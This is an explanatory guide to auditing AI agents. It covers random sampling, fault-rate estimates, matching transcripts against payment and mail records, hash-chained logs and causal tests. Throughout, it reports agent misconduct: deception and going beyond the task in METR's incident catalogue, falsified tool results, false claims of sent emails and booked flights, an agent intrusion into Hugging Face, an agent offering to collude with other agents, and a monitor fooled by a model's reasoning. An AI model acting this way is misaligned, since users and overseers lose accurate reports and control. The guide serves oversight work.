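METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which AI agents took steps that were clearly against their user's intention. METR took 18 of them from its own tests of models, choosing the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. It found another 24 by having an AI agent search public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously.

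Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes about its models. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models misbehave more than others, because a company that published no details of its incidents would have no public entries. Both deception and going beyond the task occurred in 25 of the 44 incidents (57%), but the share among all incidents could be much higher or lower, since METR favoured interesting cases. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

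The catalogue also notes that none of its incidents involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs. Because the sample is curated, this means only that nobody had found and described a case, whereas the same absence in a random sample would limit how common the behaviour could be. METR's own Hugging Face investigation did find a closely related behaviour in the falsified tool results.

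Comparisons between a few known incidents have the same weakness. Anthropic noted in a July post that, of the three models involved, only the newest stopped by itself after realising that its target was real. The company cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents could not support firm conclusions. That caution was justified, because when Anthropic later restarted the newest model from various points in the recorded run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

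To estimate a rate, the reviewer needs a random sample, in which chance alone decides which items go in. The procedure is short:

1. Number every item on the list.
2. Have a computer generate random numbers, and record the starting value (the "seed") so that anyone can repeat the draw.
3. Request the records for exactly those items.

The reviewer, not the shop, should draw the sample. The reviewer should count a missing record as missing and not accept a replacement, because the missing records may be the ones that contain faults. If the shop can produce only 96 of 100 sampled transcripts, and two of those 96 contain a fault, then between 2% and 6% of the sample contains a fault, depending on the other four.

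Reviewers can still add hand-picked cases, such as the 20 largest refunds or every order with two refunds on the same day, because these often contain the serious mistakes. They need to leave these cases out when they calculate the rate, since including them would make the agent look worse than it is.

### Drawing separately from each tool

A simple random sample of the 48,000 calls would waste most of the reviewer's time. Five-sixths of the calls are look-ups, so a sample of 300 would contain about 250 look-ups and about four address changes. Four cases are too few to show how the agent handles addresses, although a wrong address can send a parcel to a stranger.

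The solution is to divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw from each separately. Here the reviewer draws 100 calls from each of the three tools that change something.

| Tool | Calls in the quarter | Expected in a plain random 300 | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | 40,000 | 250 | 0 |
| `send_email` | 5,000 | 31 | 100 |
| `issue_refund` | 2,400 | 15 | 100 |
| `change_address` | 600 | 4 | 100 |

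The reviewer must then weight the results, because the three groups differ in size. Suppose the reviewer finds faults in two of the sampled emails, three of the refunds and six of the address changes. Scaled to all calls, that is 100 faulty emails (2% of 5,000), 72 faulty refunds (3% of 2,400) and 36 faulty address changes (6% of 600). The total is 208 faults in 8,000 calls, or 2.6%. Without weighting, the sample gives 11 faults in 300, or 3.7%, which is too high because address changes make up a third of the sample but only 7.5% of the calls.

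The reviewer will still see many look-ups without sampling them, since the transcript of a sampled refund includes the look-up that came before it. But some conversations contain only look-ups. If the agent read out another customer's address in one of these, none of the 300 draws could reveal it. A reviewer interested in privacy should add a fourth group for look-ups. The reviewer could also draw separately within a tool, for example from refunds just under €50, where an agent avoiding the approval step would keep its payments.

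### How many to draw

The size of the sample depends on how rare the fault is and how precise the answer needs to be. Suppose a share *p* of calls are faulty. The chance that one random draw misses the fault is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* draws all miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one faulty call is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Calls drawn | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
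|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

So a reviewer needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault at least once, but the shop's agent made only 2,400 refunds in the quarter. For a fault that rare, the reviewer would have to check almost every refund, probably with software, or accept that the sample will most likely miss it.

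The same formula gives the highest fault rate that could reasonably have produced a clean result. Suppose the reviewer reads 100 address changes and finds nothing wrong. Setting (1 − *p*)^100 equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives just under 3%, or about 18 faulty changes out of 600. (The exact limit is 16, because the reviewer has already cleared a sixth of the list.) Sixteen parcels sent to the wrong street would matter a good deal to the shop, and a clean sample of 100 doesn't rule them out.

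If *n* random draws contain no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1%, and one of 3,000 puts it at about 0.1%.

If the sample does contain faults, the reviewer can calculate a range around the result. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval. Where *f* is the share of faults in the sample and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

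(*f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Five faults in 100 refunds gives a range from 2.2% to 11.2%, or about 50 to 270 of the quarter's refunds. An insurer may find that too wide to set a price. Reading 400 refunds and finding 20 faults would narrow the range to between 3.3% and 7.6%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many draws.

The length of the list has little effect on a sample's precision unless the sample is a sizeable part of the list. A random 100 from 5,000 emails gives nearly the same precision as a random 100 from 5 million. A large company therefore has no good reason to say that its agent takes too many actions to sample, and a small shop needs almost as large a sample for the same precision.

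### Searching for rare events

Some events are so rare that random sampling is impractical. In Anthropic's first review, the three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic therefore had to search the full set with software.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, the logs of subagents (helper agents that another agent starts) and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four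 known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that no large group of similar incidents remains in those records, but it is weaker than one might expect from the figure of 481 million. The first stage would have missed any incident without the signs it looked for, and Claude could have misjudged some of the transcripts that reached the second. In separate tests, Anthropic found that a new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Finding four incidents again is a modest test of the search, since the people who ran it knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic's wording also does not rule out milder cases, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

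METR had similar trouble in the Hugging Face investigation. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts for falsified tool results and found them in at least 96, or about 7%. The search missed several cases that METR already knew about, so METR expects the real share to be somewhat higher. Reviewers should treat a count made by software as a minimum unless someone has measured how much the software misses.

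One way to estimate how much the search misses is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If people read 300 of the shop's unflagged transcripts and found no faults, probably fewer than 1 in 100 of the unflagged transcripts would contain one. This method is too imprecise for Anthropic's records. If people read 3,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found nothing, then by the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 could still contain an incident, or about 470,000 transcripts. A better check is to plant several kinds of realistic incidents among the transcripts, without telling whoever runs the search what they look like, and count how many it finds.

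According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has also scanned around 40,000 transcripts from its older tests, containing close to four million messages, for signs of similar behaviour.

### Rates from tests

AISI reviewed all 122 of its runs, so they can be used to calculate a rate. An agent took unsanctioned action in 10 of them (8.2%, with a Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14%). The interval treats the runs as a sample from many repetitions of the same exercise.

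The range is probably too narrow even as an estimate for that exercise, because the formula assumes that the runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. An earlier run could therefore have caused a later one to go wrong.

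The rate also differed widely between models. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21% of Mythos 5's runs, against 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, had no such actions, which is still compatible with a rate of nearly 7% by the same calculation as before.

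These differences are suggestive, but AISI's report does not establish that the two models ran under matching conditions, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out. The exercise used two simulated networks, one harder than the other, and AISI had made errors in the instructions for some runs. If one model had more runs on the harder network or with the faulty instructions, it would have had more reason to look for a way around the task.

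The 8% is even less informative about agents in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual in ways that probably raised it. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. The task was to break into a network. In a number of runs, the faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid acting on outside systems, and its monitoring could not block an action as it happened.

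The shop's agent works under almost none of these conditions, so the 8% rate does not show how often it would do something similar. AISI says that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It is now adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring to its tests, so a lower rate in its next exercise would not by itself show that the models had improved.

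## Collecting the records and confirming the effect

The reviewer of the invented shop has a random sample of 100 refund calls. Each call is only a request that the harness or the payment firm may have refused. To find out which calls moved money, the reviewer has to collect other records. The most useful are those the agent could not have written or influenced.

### Five records of one refund

The €40 refund for the broken lamp can leave traces in five places. The table lists them from least to most independent of the agent. (A gateway is a server that some operators place between their agents and their tools, so that every call passes through one point.)

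| Record | What produces it | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The model | "Your €40 refund is on its way" | The model can write this without making a call |
| The transcript | The harness, from the model's text and the tools' results | The call, its inputs and the result | A tool's result may be false or simulated |
| The harness or gateway log | The software that runs or forwards the call | The permission decision and the exact time | The shop can edit it |
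| The operating-system or network log | The computer or the network equipment | A connection to the payment firm at that time | Usually no amount, because the traffic is encrypted |
| The receiving-side record | The payment firm | The refund and its ledger entry | Nothing about why the refund happened |

The transcript ranks low because the model wrote much of it and the rest is tool results, which can be false. METR and Redwood Research found false results in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The shop's agent has four narrow tools and no access to the computer that stores its transcripts, so the risk is small. If an agent can run commands on a computer, the reviewer should ask where the operator keeps each log and whether the agent's account can write to it. A log that the harness sends straight to a separate machine is better evidence than one on the agent's machine.

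A record can be independent of the agent without being independent of the operator. The shop runs the harness and the network, so a reviewer who suspects the owner of hiding mistakes should treat the first four records as one source. For address changes, the receiving-side record is also the shop's own, since it is the order database. The nearest outside record is the courier's, which includes the address on the parcel.

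The payment firm's entry is the hardest to fake, but it doesn't show whether the agent had grounds for the refund. A reviewer therefore needs a record from each end, normally the transcript and the receiving-side record, and needs the logs in between only if those two don't match. A small shop can manage this as long as it saves the logs. For an agent that writes and runs its own programs, the reviewer should request the operating-system log from the start, because a single "run this script" call can start dozens of programs and change hundreds of files.

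### The record that settles each kind of action

| Action | Records to request | Decisive record |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that only reads | Transcript, harness log, database access log | The access log entry, with the records returned |
| A system change | Transcript, harness log, change history, backups | The state before and after |
| A transaction | Transcript, approval, payment firm's export | The ledger entry |
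| An external message | Transcript, mail server log, the message itself | The delivery record or the recipient's copy |

To confirm an address change, the reviewer needs the address from both before and after the call. The new address alone is weak evidence, because the order may already have had it or a staff member may have entered it later. Many databases keep a history of each change, with the old value, the new value, the time and the account that made it. If the shop's database doesn't, the previous night's backup can supply the old value. The reviewer should read the current value directly from the database rather than ask the agent to look it up.

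Comparing states also reveals calls that sound drastic but changed nothing. Some cloud services offer a "dry run" setting that simulates a command without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the July intrusion, said the agent had used this setting on every destructive cloud command it sent (Fortune, 2026). A reviewer who counted those commands by name would have recorded damage they did not cause.

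For a refund, the decisive record is the entry in the payment firm's ledger, since a refund can exist for some time before the money moves. The reviewer should get the export from the payment firm, or through read-only access to the shop's account, because anyone can edit a spreadsheet or a screenshot. Searching by order number as well as by refund identifier will help if a lost reply caused the agent to refund the same lamp twice, because the second refund will have a different identifier. Repeating the search a month later will catch refunds that the customer's bank sent back.

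When `send_email` returns "sent", the shop's own mail server has usually taken the message and will try to deliver it. That server's log records whether the recipient's server then accepted or refused the message. Even an accepted message may land in a spam folder, so the log shows delivery but not that anyone read it. The recipient's copy is the best evidence of what arrived, including any attachments. Customers may not want to share their email, so the shop can keep an archive copy of everything it sends, although this shows only what left the shop.

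### The fields that join the records

These records are useful only if the reviewer can tell that they describe the same action. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a standard format for agent logs that includes most of the fields needed. The format makes a good checklist, but it has no official standing. It was one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and it expired on 29 September 2026.

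The next table shows how the fields might line up for the lamp refund. The identifiers and times are invented.

| Field | Transcript | Harness log | Payment firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | `run_3381` | `run_3381` | Absent |
| Call | `call_07` | `call_07` | `call_07`, if the shop sent it along |
| Refund | `rf_5518` | `rf_5518` | `rf_5518` |
| Inputs | Order 2093, €40 | Order 2093, €40 | Payment for order 2093, €40 |
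| Time | Sequence only | 14:02:11 UTC | 14:02:12 UTC |
| Permission decision | Absent | Allowed, under €50 | Absent |
| Versions of model, instructions and harness | Absent | Present | Absent |

The best way to link the records is an identifier that both sides store. Without one, the reviewer has to match refunds by amount and time, which fails when the agent refunds €40 to two customers within the same minute. Of the three records, only the harness log contains the permission decision and the software versions, so a shop that saves only transcripts cannot show which rule applied or which version of the agent made the refund.

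Missing inputs can make a log nearly useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call without the query or the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. The paper also proves that if the log format leaves out a field that a rule depends on, no number of entries will show whether the agent complied. If the shop's log had no field for approvals, the reviewer could read every refund above €50 and still not know whether staff had approved them. The correct finding would be that compliance can't be determined from the log, not that there were no violations.

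The log also needs to include attempts that failed. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary message or found a way around the policy. Sharif's format has five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. A "success" entry is still the harness's own record, and it doesn't replace the payment firm's ledger.

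To protect personal data, Sharif's format replaces each call's inputs with a fingerprint, a short code computed from them. A reviewer who receives the original inputs separately can confirm that they match the log, but nobody can search the fingerprints for refunds above €50. An operator that logs this way should also store the originals securely.

Matching records by time can be difficult. The shop's clock may run on local time while the payment firm uses UTC, the international reference time, and some transcripts have no times for individual actions. OpenAI gave METR approximate start and end times for each agent's transcript but said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions within its time and computing limits, so METR's investigators had to estimate them.

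### False reports of success

An agent's account of its own work can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports on joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three models 12 routine tasks, such as processing refunds, scheduling meetings and booking flights. People read a 10% sample of the transcripts, then looked for the same odd behaviour in others. The cases below therefore show that agents misreport their actions, but not how often.

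In one task, an agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. It noted in its reasoning that it could not read the file or attach it. Two steps later, it sent an email stating that the handbook was attached, but the tool call contained no attachment. A reviewer could catch this from the transcript alone by reading the call's inputs, but someone who read only the email's text would probably think the handbook had been sent.

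In the flight-booking case, the agent clicked the "Pay" button on a booking site, and the tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. When it did take a snapshot, the browser still showed the payment form. It clicked again and claimed to see the reservation details, again without taking a snapshot. It then created two entries in a real Google Calendar, with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

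The calendar entries were real effects, and Google's records would confirm them. But the agent had filled the entries with details of a reservation it had never seen. A reviewer who took them as evidence of the flight would be relying on the agent's own claim. A receiving system's record confirms only effects in that system, so the reviewer has to check the booking with the airline or the booking site.

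Agents can also wrongly report that they did not do something. In a refund task, an agent recognised that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags on her account, but it included them in its reply and then noted that it had not revealed them. A privacy reviewer who relied on that note would have counted this as a success.

Other errors are easy to miss because the call looks normal. In a few of the onboarding runs, agents guessed an employee's email address instead of looking it up, and in six cases they used the same wrong domain. The transcript contains a real call with a message and a plausible address. On a live system, the mail server's log would show whether the message had bounced or gone to a stranger.

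To check for all of these errors, the reviewer can list every action the agent claims in its messages to have taken and find the call, the result and the receiving-side record for each. The reviewer should then go through the calls in the same way, because an agent may also do things it never mentions.

Confirming effects can also change the measured fault rate. Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" when the agent never reached the step it concerned, since an unsent email can't leak anything. In the Korean institute's runs of its own scenarios, this happened for 19.1% of one model's safety criteria. If the shop's reviewer sampled 100 emails and 10 never went out, two privacy faults among the rest would be a rate of 2 in 90, or 2.2%, and the 10 unsent emails would need a separate explanation.

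### Simulated tools

Developers often connect agents to simulated tools, because a test that makes real refunds is expensive and hard to undo. Most of the tools in the two institutes' tests ran on local servers that behaved almost identically to the real ones, with data the testers had written and time stamps they could set. The testers also tried to hide local web addresses and file paths that might have revealed the simulation. They found the workplace chat service Slack hard to copy, so they connected the agent to a real workspace, where its messages appeared as they would to ordinary users.

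A transcript from such a test can therefore contain a simulated database query followed by a real message in the same format. Neither the wording of the results nor the model's opinion reliably shows which actions were real. Baek and colleagues found that agents rarely stated that they were in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it took the real internet for a simulation.

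To find out whether the effect was real, the reviewer can look up the refund or message identifier in the receiving company's live records, where a simulated one will not appear. If the receiving company won't help, the operator can supply the harness settings for that run, including each tool's network address and the key it used, since payment firms usually issue separate keys for test and live accounts. The reviewer can also check the network log for a connection to the payment firm. If the harness never connected, the result came from somewhere else. In a live demonstration, the reviewer can play the customer and see whether the agent's email arrives in their own inbox.

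Simulated samples are still useful if the supplier labels them as simulated. They show that the model will request a refund in a given situation, but not that the harness would pass the request on or that the payment firm would accept it.

### Two refunds that do not match

For each of the 100 sampled refund calls, the shop's reviewer writes down what the transcript implies should exist at the payment firm: a refund of the stated amount if the call succeeded, and nothing if the harness refused it. The reviewer then searches the firm's export covering the quarter.

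Suppose 98 match and two do not. In one mismatch, the transcript contains a successful €30 refund, but the export does not. In the other, the transcript ends with a timeout, but the export contains a €25 refund for the same order.

| Mismatch | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the transcript, nothing at the firm | The refund fell outside the export's dates | Request an extra day on either side |
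| | The harness was using the firm's test account | Search the test account for the identifier |
| | The customer had paid by another route, such as a gift card | Look up how the customer paid |
| | The tool result in the transcript was false | Compare the harness and network logs |
| Timeout in the transcript, refund at the firm | The firm made the refund, but its reply was lost | Compare the times in the firm's record and the harness log |
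| | A staff member saw the failure and issued the refund by hand | See which account created the refund |

The reviewer can start with the dates. If the shop is two hours ahead of UTC and the payment firm records times in UTC, a refund the shop made at 00:30 on 1 April would be dated 22:30 on 31 March in the firm's records. An export for April to June would leave it out, even though nobody had made a mistake. The timeout needs a closer look because the agent may have told the customer that the refund had failed, and the customer may have asked for it again. The reviewer should search for a second refund on that order.

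A match shows that the money moved as the transcript implies, even if the customer had no right to it, and a mismatch may be the fault of the export, the harness or a member of staff. It would therefore be wrong to report that the agent is 98% accurate. The two mismatches also come from a sample of 100, and the Wilson interval suggests that about 0.6% to 7% of the quarter's refund calls might not match. If nobody can explain the missing €30, the reviewer should record it as unresolved and could ask the customer for a bank statement, which neither the shop nor the payment firm controls.

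### Logs that reveal tampering

The logs in the middle of the ranking are only as trustworthy as the people who can edit them. One partial remedy is a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains a fingerprint, or hash, of the entry before it. Even a tiny change to an entry produces a completely different fingerprint. In Sharif's format the rule is:

fingerprint stored in entry *N* = SHA-256(entry *N* − 1, written out in a fixed layout)

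SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns any text into a code of 64 characters. The fixed layout ensures that the same entry always gives the same code. Here is a short chain with invented codes, cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run starts | None | `4b1e` |
| 2 | Refund of €400, no approval | `4b1e` | `9c07` |
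| 3 | Email to customer | `9c07` | `e2a5` |

If someone later changes €400 to €40, the fingerprint of entry 2 becomes, say, `71d3`. Entry 3 still contains the old one, `9c07`, so anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will see that the log has changed. Hiding the edit would require replacing the fingerprint stored in entry 3, which changes entry 3's own fingerprint, and then doing the same for every later entry.

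Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate the chain in a few seconds. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about programmer Brian Kuan's open-source logging package, points out that a company could delete an embarrassing day, recalculate the chain and end up with a consistent file. The same method would hide an edit. A chain that only the operator holds therefore protects against an intruder or an agent that can alter single entries, but it gives outsiders little protection against the operator.

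Omissions are even harder to detect. If the harness never logged a refund, the entries before and after it would still link correctly, because the chain covers only what the harness wrote down. In Sharif's format, each run also has a separate chain, so an operator could leave out a whole run without breaking any link. A chain also doesn't show whether a tool result was true when it was logged.

An outside witness solves part of this. The witness is a person or service beyond the operator's control that regularly stores two numbers: how many entries the log contains and the fingerprint of the latest one. Suppose the witness recorded 5,000 entries ending in `e2a5` on Tuesday night. If the shop later removes or alters any of those entries, the numbers will no longer match. The shop can still change entries written since the witness last recorded the numbers, so a daily witness leaves up to a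 day's entries unprotected. Kuan plans to fund his project with a hosted witness service, which gives him a commercial interest in the idea, but the reasoning holds without his service. A small shop could email the two numbers to its accountant every night.

A witness cannot show that an entry was never made. Only the earlier test of the list, which starts from the payment firm's records, can do that.

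Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and digitally signed. A signature lets an outsider check that an entry came from the holder of a particular key, though the operator may hold that key. They found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Added delay is a weak reason to leave it out. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for a customer waiting for a refund to notice.

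### Putting two companies' records together

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how these records complement each other when no single organisation has them all. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own servers but not who was responsible. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but did not connect them with the incident until 20 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, already described the intruder as an autonomous agent, though the company did not know which model powered it. Staff had used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, build a timeline and separate real effects from decoy activity. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own servers, which also kept the log and the passwords in it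 inside the company.

Identifiers then linked the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at an outside service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so the two companies might have been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, which made the connection much stronger. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first report as the victim's view, to which OpenAI added the part that Hugging Face could not have known.

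Hugging Face published its full timeline on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary, which describes the method. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's own logs from an outside server the agent had used. Staff matched these logs to Hugging Face's system records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. This count is a minimum because they could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

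The number of actions is also a poor measure of the effect. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the total overstates the intrusion. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, but that count leaves out the unauthorised access the company found to its internal systems.

OpenAI's report has its own table of events, also in UTC, so the two timelines can be roughly compared. It puts the agents' first use of the outside server to run code at 08:30 on 9 July, about six hours after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. Both times may be right, because Hugging Face counted submissions to that server as well as commands that ran on it. A reviewer who finds such a gap should ask what each side counted before concluding that either is wrong.

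Few organisations could do this matching by hand. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that manual reconstruction was impractical because staff had to connect thousands of faint signals across several systems. Reading one action a minute without a break would take 12 days. But AI models also make mistakes. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse OpenAI's transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the intrusion. A reviewer who uses a model to match records should check a random share of the matches by hand.

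A third set of records came from a threat-intelligence team outside both companies. The team had been monitoring public pages on Hugging Face and had automatically catalogued two that the agent was using for storage. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the team listed 544 files and retrieved 510 of them, with its own time stamps. The files cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign, so they cannot confirm the whole timeline. For those hours, though, they can be used to check the companies' records independently, because neither company could have altered the copies afterwards.

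A reconstruction can change after publication. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its stated duration for the campaign and its description of the datasets. On 30 July it also corrected its account of which outside parties were involved, because the maintainers of the test that OpenAI was running had no part in the incident. Anyone who relied on the 27 July version could have blamed the wrong people, so a reviewer should save a dated copy of every record and check for corrections before naming anyone.

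## Testing whether the action caused the harm

Records from both ends can confirm that an agent changed an address, but not that the change harmed anyone. If a parcel disappears the day after an agent edited the order, the edit may be the cause, but the courier may also have lost the box or the warehouse may have sent out the wrong one. An insurer needs to know which of these happened to decide on a claim.

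### The but-for test

Lawyers and accident investigators usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the action. If it would not have, the action was a cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The reviewer compares what happened with an imagined case in which the agent did not act and everything else up to that point was the same. Nobody can observe the imagined case, so the reviewer has to work it out from how the shop's systems fit together.

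Suppose a customer of the invented shop orders a lamp and gives the correct address. The warehouse prints the label at 09:58. At 10:02 the agent calls `change_address` and mistakenly enters the address of another customer with the same surname. The courier collects the parcel that afternoon, but it never arrives.

The agent did make an incorrect change, but it came four minutes too late to affect the delivery. The box already had a label with the correct address, and the courier delivers to the address on the label. If the agent had done nothing, the same box would have left with the same label and still gone astray, so the change did not cause the loss.

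This reasoning holds only if that label was the courier's only source for the address. Staff can reprint a label until the parcel leaves the warehouse, so the reviewer should check the printer's log for a second label. Some couriers also receive addresses electronically, and a late change could reach the driver that way. The reviewer should also check the clocks, because if the printer's clock ran five minutes slow, the warehouse actually printed the label at 10:03, after the change. The courier's scan of the label is better evidence than any of the times, because it shows the address on the box.

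The reviewer should also apply the test to what the agent failed to do. Suppose the customer wrote at 09:30 to say that she had moved, but the agent didn't enter her new address until 10:02. If the parcel went to her old home, the delay caused the loss, not the address change, because a prompt update would have corrected the order before the warehouse printed the label. A reviewer who reads only the tool calls will miss this, because the call itself is correct. The reviewer also needs to check when the customer wrote.

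Under EU consumer law, the seller normally bears the risk until the buyer has the goods, so the shop has to put things right for the customer whoever lost the parcel. The shop still needs to know whether the agent caused the loss, to decide whether to claim against the courier or repair the agent.

### When the test clears everyone

Now suppose that a clerk made the same change at 10:01, a minute before the agent, and the warehouse printed the label at 10:05. The clerk and the agent had both opened the wrong customer's record. The label has the wrong address, and the lamp goes to a stranger.

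If either the clerk or the agent had not acted, the other's action would still have misdirected the parcel, though the agent's would have done so a minute later. The but-for test therefore counts neither action as a cause, even though the lamp went to a stranger because somebody entered the wrong address. Philosophers call this pre-emption, in which one cause produces the harm and prevents another from producing it.

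The test also fails when two causes are each sufficient and neither prevents the other from taking effect. Suppose the shop has €500 in its account, and a supplier is due to collect €460 at noon. Just before noon, the agent wrongly refunds €50 to one customer and a clerk wrongly refunds €50 to another. The balance falls to €400 and the supplier's payment fails. With only one of the refunds, the balance would have been €450 and the payment would still have failed, but it would have gone through if neither refund had been made.

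Several copies of one agent are more likely than a clerk and an agent to make the same mistake in the same minute, because the copies share a model and instructions. If reviewers apply the but-for test to each copy separately, they could clear all of them on the grounds that the other copies would have caused the harm anyway.

### Holding some facts fixed

The best-known fix for the but-for test is the definition of "actual causation" that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005. Halpern published a simpler version in 2015. To apply it, the reviewer first writes down how each fact depends on the others. An action then counts as a cause if the action and the harm both happened, the harm would have disappeared without the action while some of the other facts stayed as they really were, and the cause includes nothing unnecessary. The but-for test is the special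 case in which the reviewer holds none of the other facts fixed.

For the misdirected lamp, the dependencies are:

```
agent altered the record = agent made the call AND clerk had not already altered the record
label is wrong = clerk altered the record OR agent altered the record
```

The agent's call altered nothing, because the clerk had already entered the wrong address. To test the clerk's change, the reviewer removes it while still assuming that the agent's call altered nothing. The record then keeps the correct address, the label is right and the lamp arrives, so the clerk's change was a cause. If the reviewer removes the agent's call instead, the clerk's change still produces the wrong label, whichever facts are held fixed, so the agent's call was not a cause.

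The imagined situation is artificial, because without the clerk the agent's call would have altered the record. Holding fixed the fact that the call did not alter it isolates how the wrong address actually reached the label.

Under the 2015 definition, the two refunds together caused the failed payment, and each refund is part of that cause. Under the 2005 definition, each refund is a cause by itself, because the reviewer is also allowed to set other facts to values they did not actually have, such as the clerk making no refund. The difference hardly matters to a reviewer, because the agent's refund is at least part of the cause under both definitions.

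The answer depends on which dependencies the reviewer writes down. Someone could instead describe the database by saying that the label takes the last address anyone entered. That description omits the fact that the agent's call changed nothing, so the reviewer cannot hold that fact fixed, and the two address changes become a joint cause, like the two refunds. Halpern accepts that a causal claim is relative to a model of the situation. This moves the argument from the cause to the model, but records can help settle it there. Here the database's change history has an entry for 10:02 with identical old and new addresses, which supports the equations above.

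The agent still entered a stranger's address, so the reviewer counts its call as a fault in the error rate, but the call doesn't count towards the losses that the agent caused.

If the shop keeps no change history or copies of its labels, a reviewer can't determine whether the agent caused a particular loss, but can still estimate how many losses it caused. Suppose 30 of the 600 orders whose address the agent changed went astray, or 5%, against 2% of the shop's other orders. At the 2% rate, 12 of the 600 would have gone astray anyway, so the changes may have caused the other 18. There would then be about a 60% chance (18 in 30) that the agent's change caused any given loss in this group. The estimate assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, and they probably aren't, because people who change an address have often just moved. Orders whose address staff changed would make a fairer comparison.

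### Other people's decisions

Only a printer and a courier were involved between the agent's call and the loss of the lamp. In two incidents that became public in the summer of 2026, the outcome also depended on what other organisations and people did.

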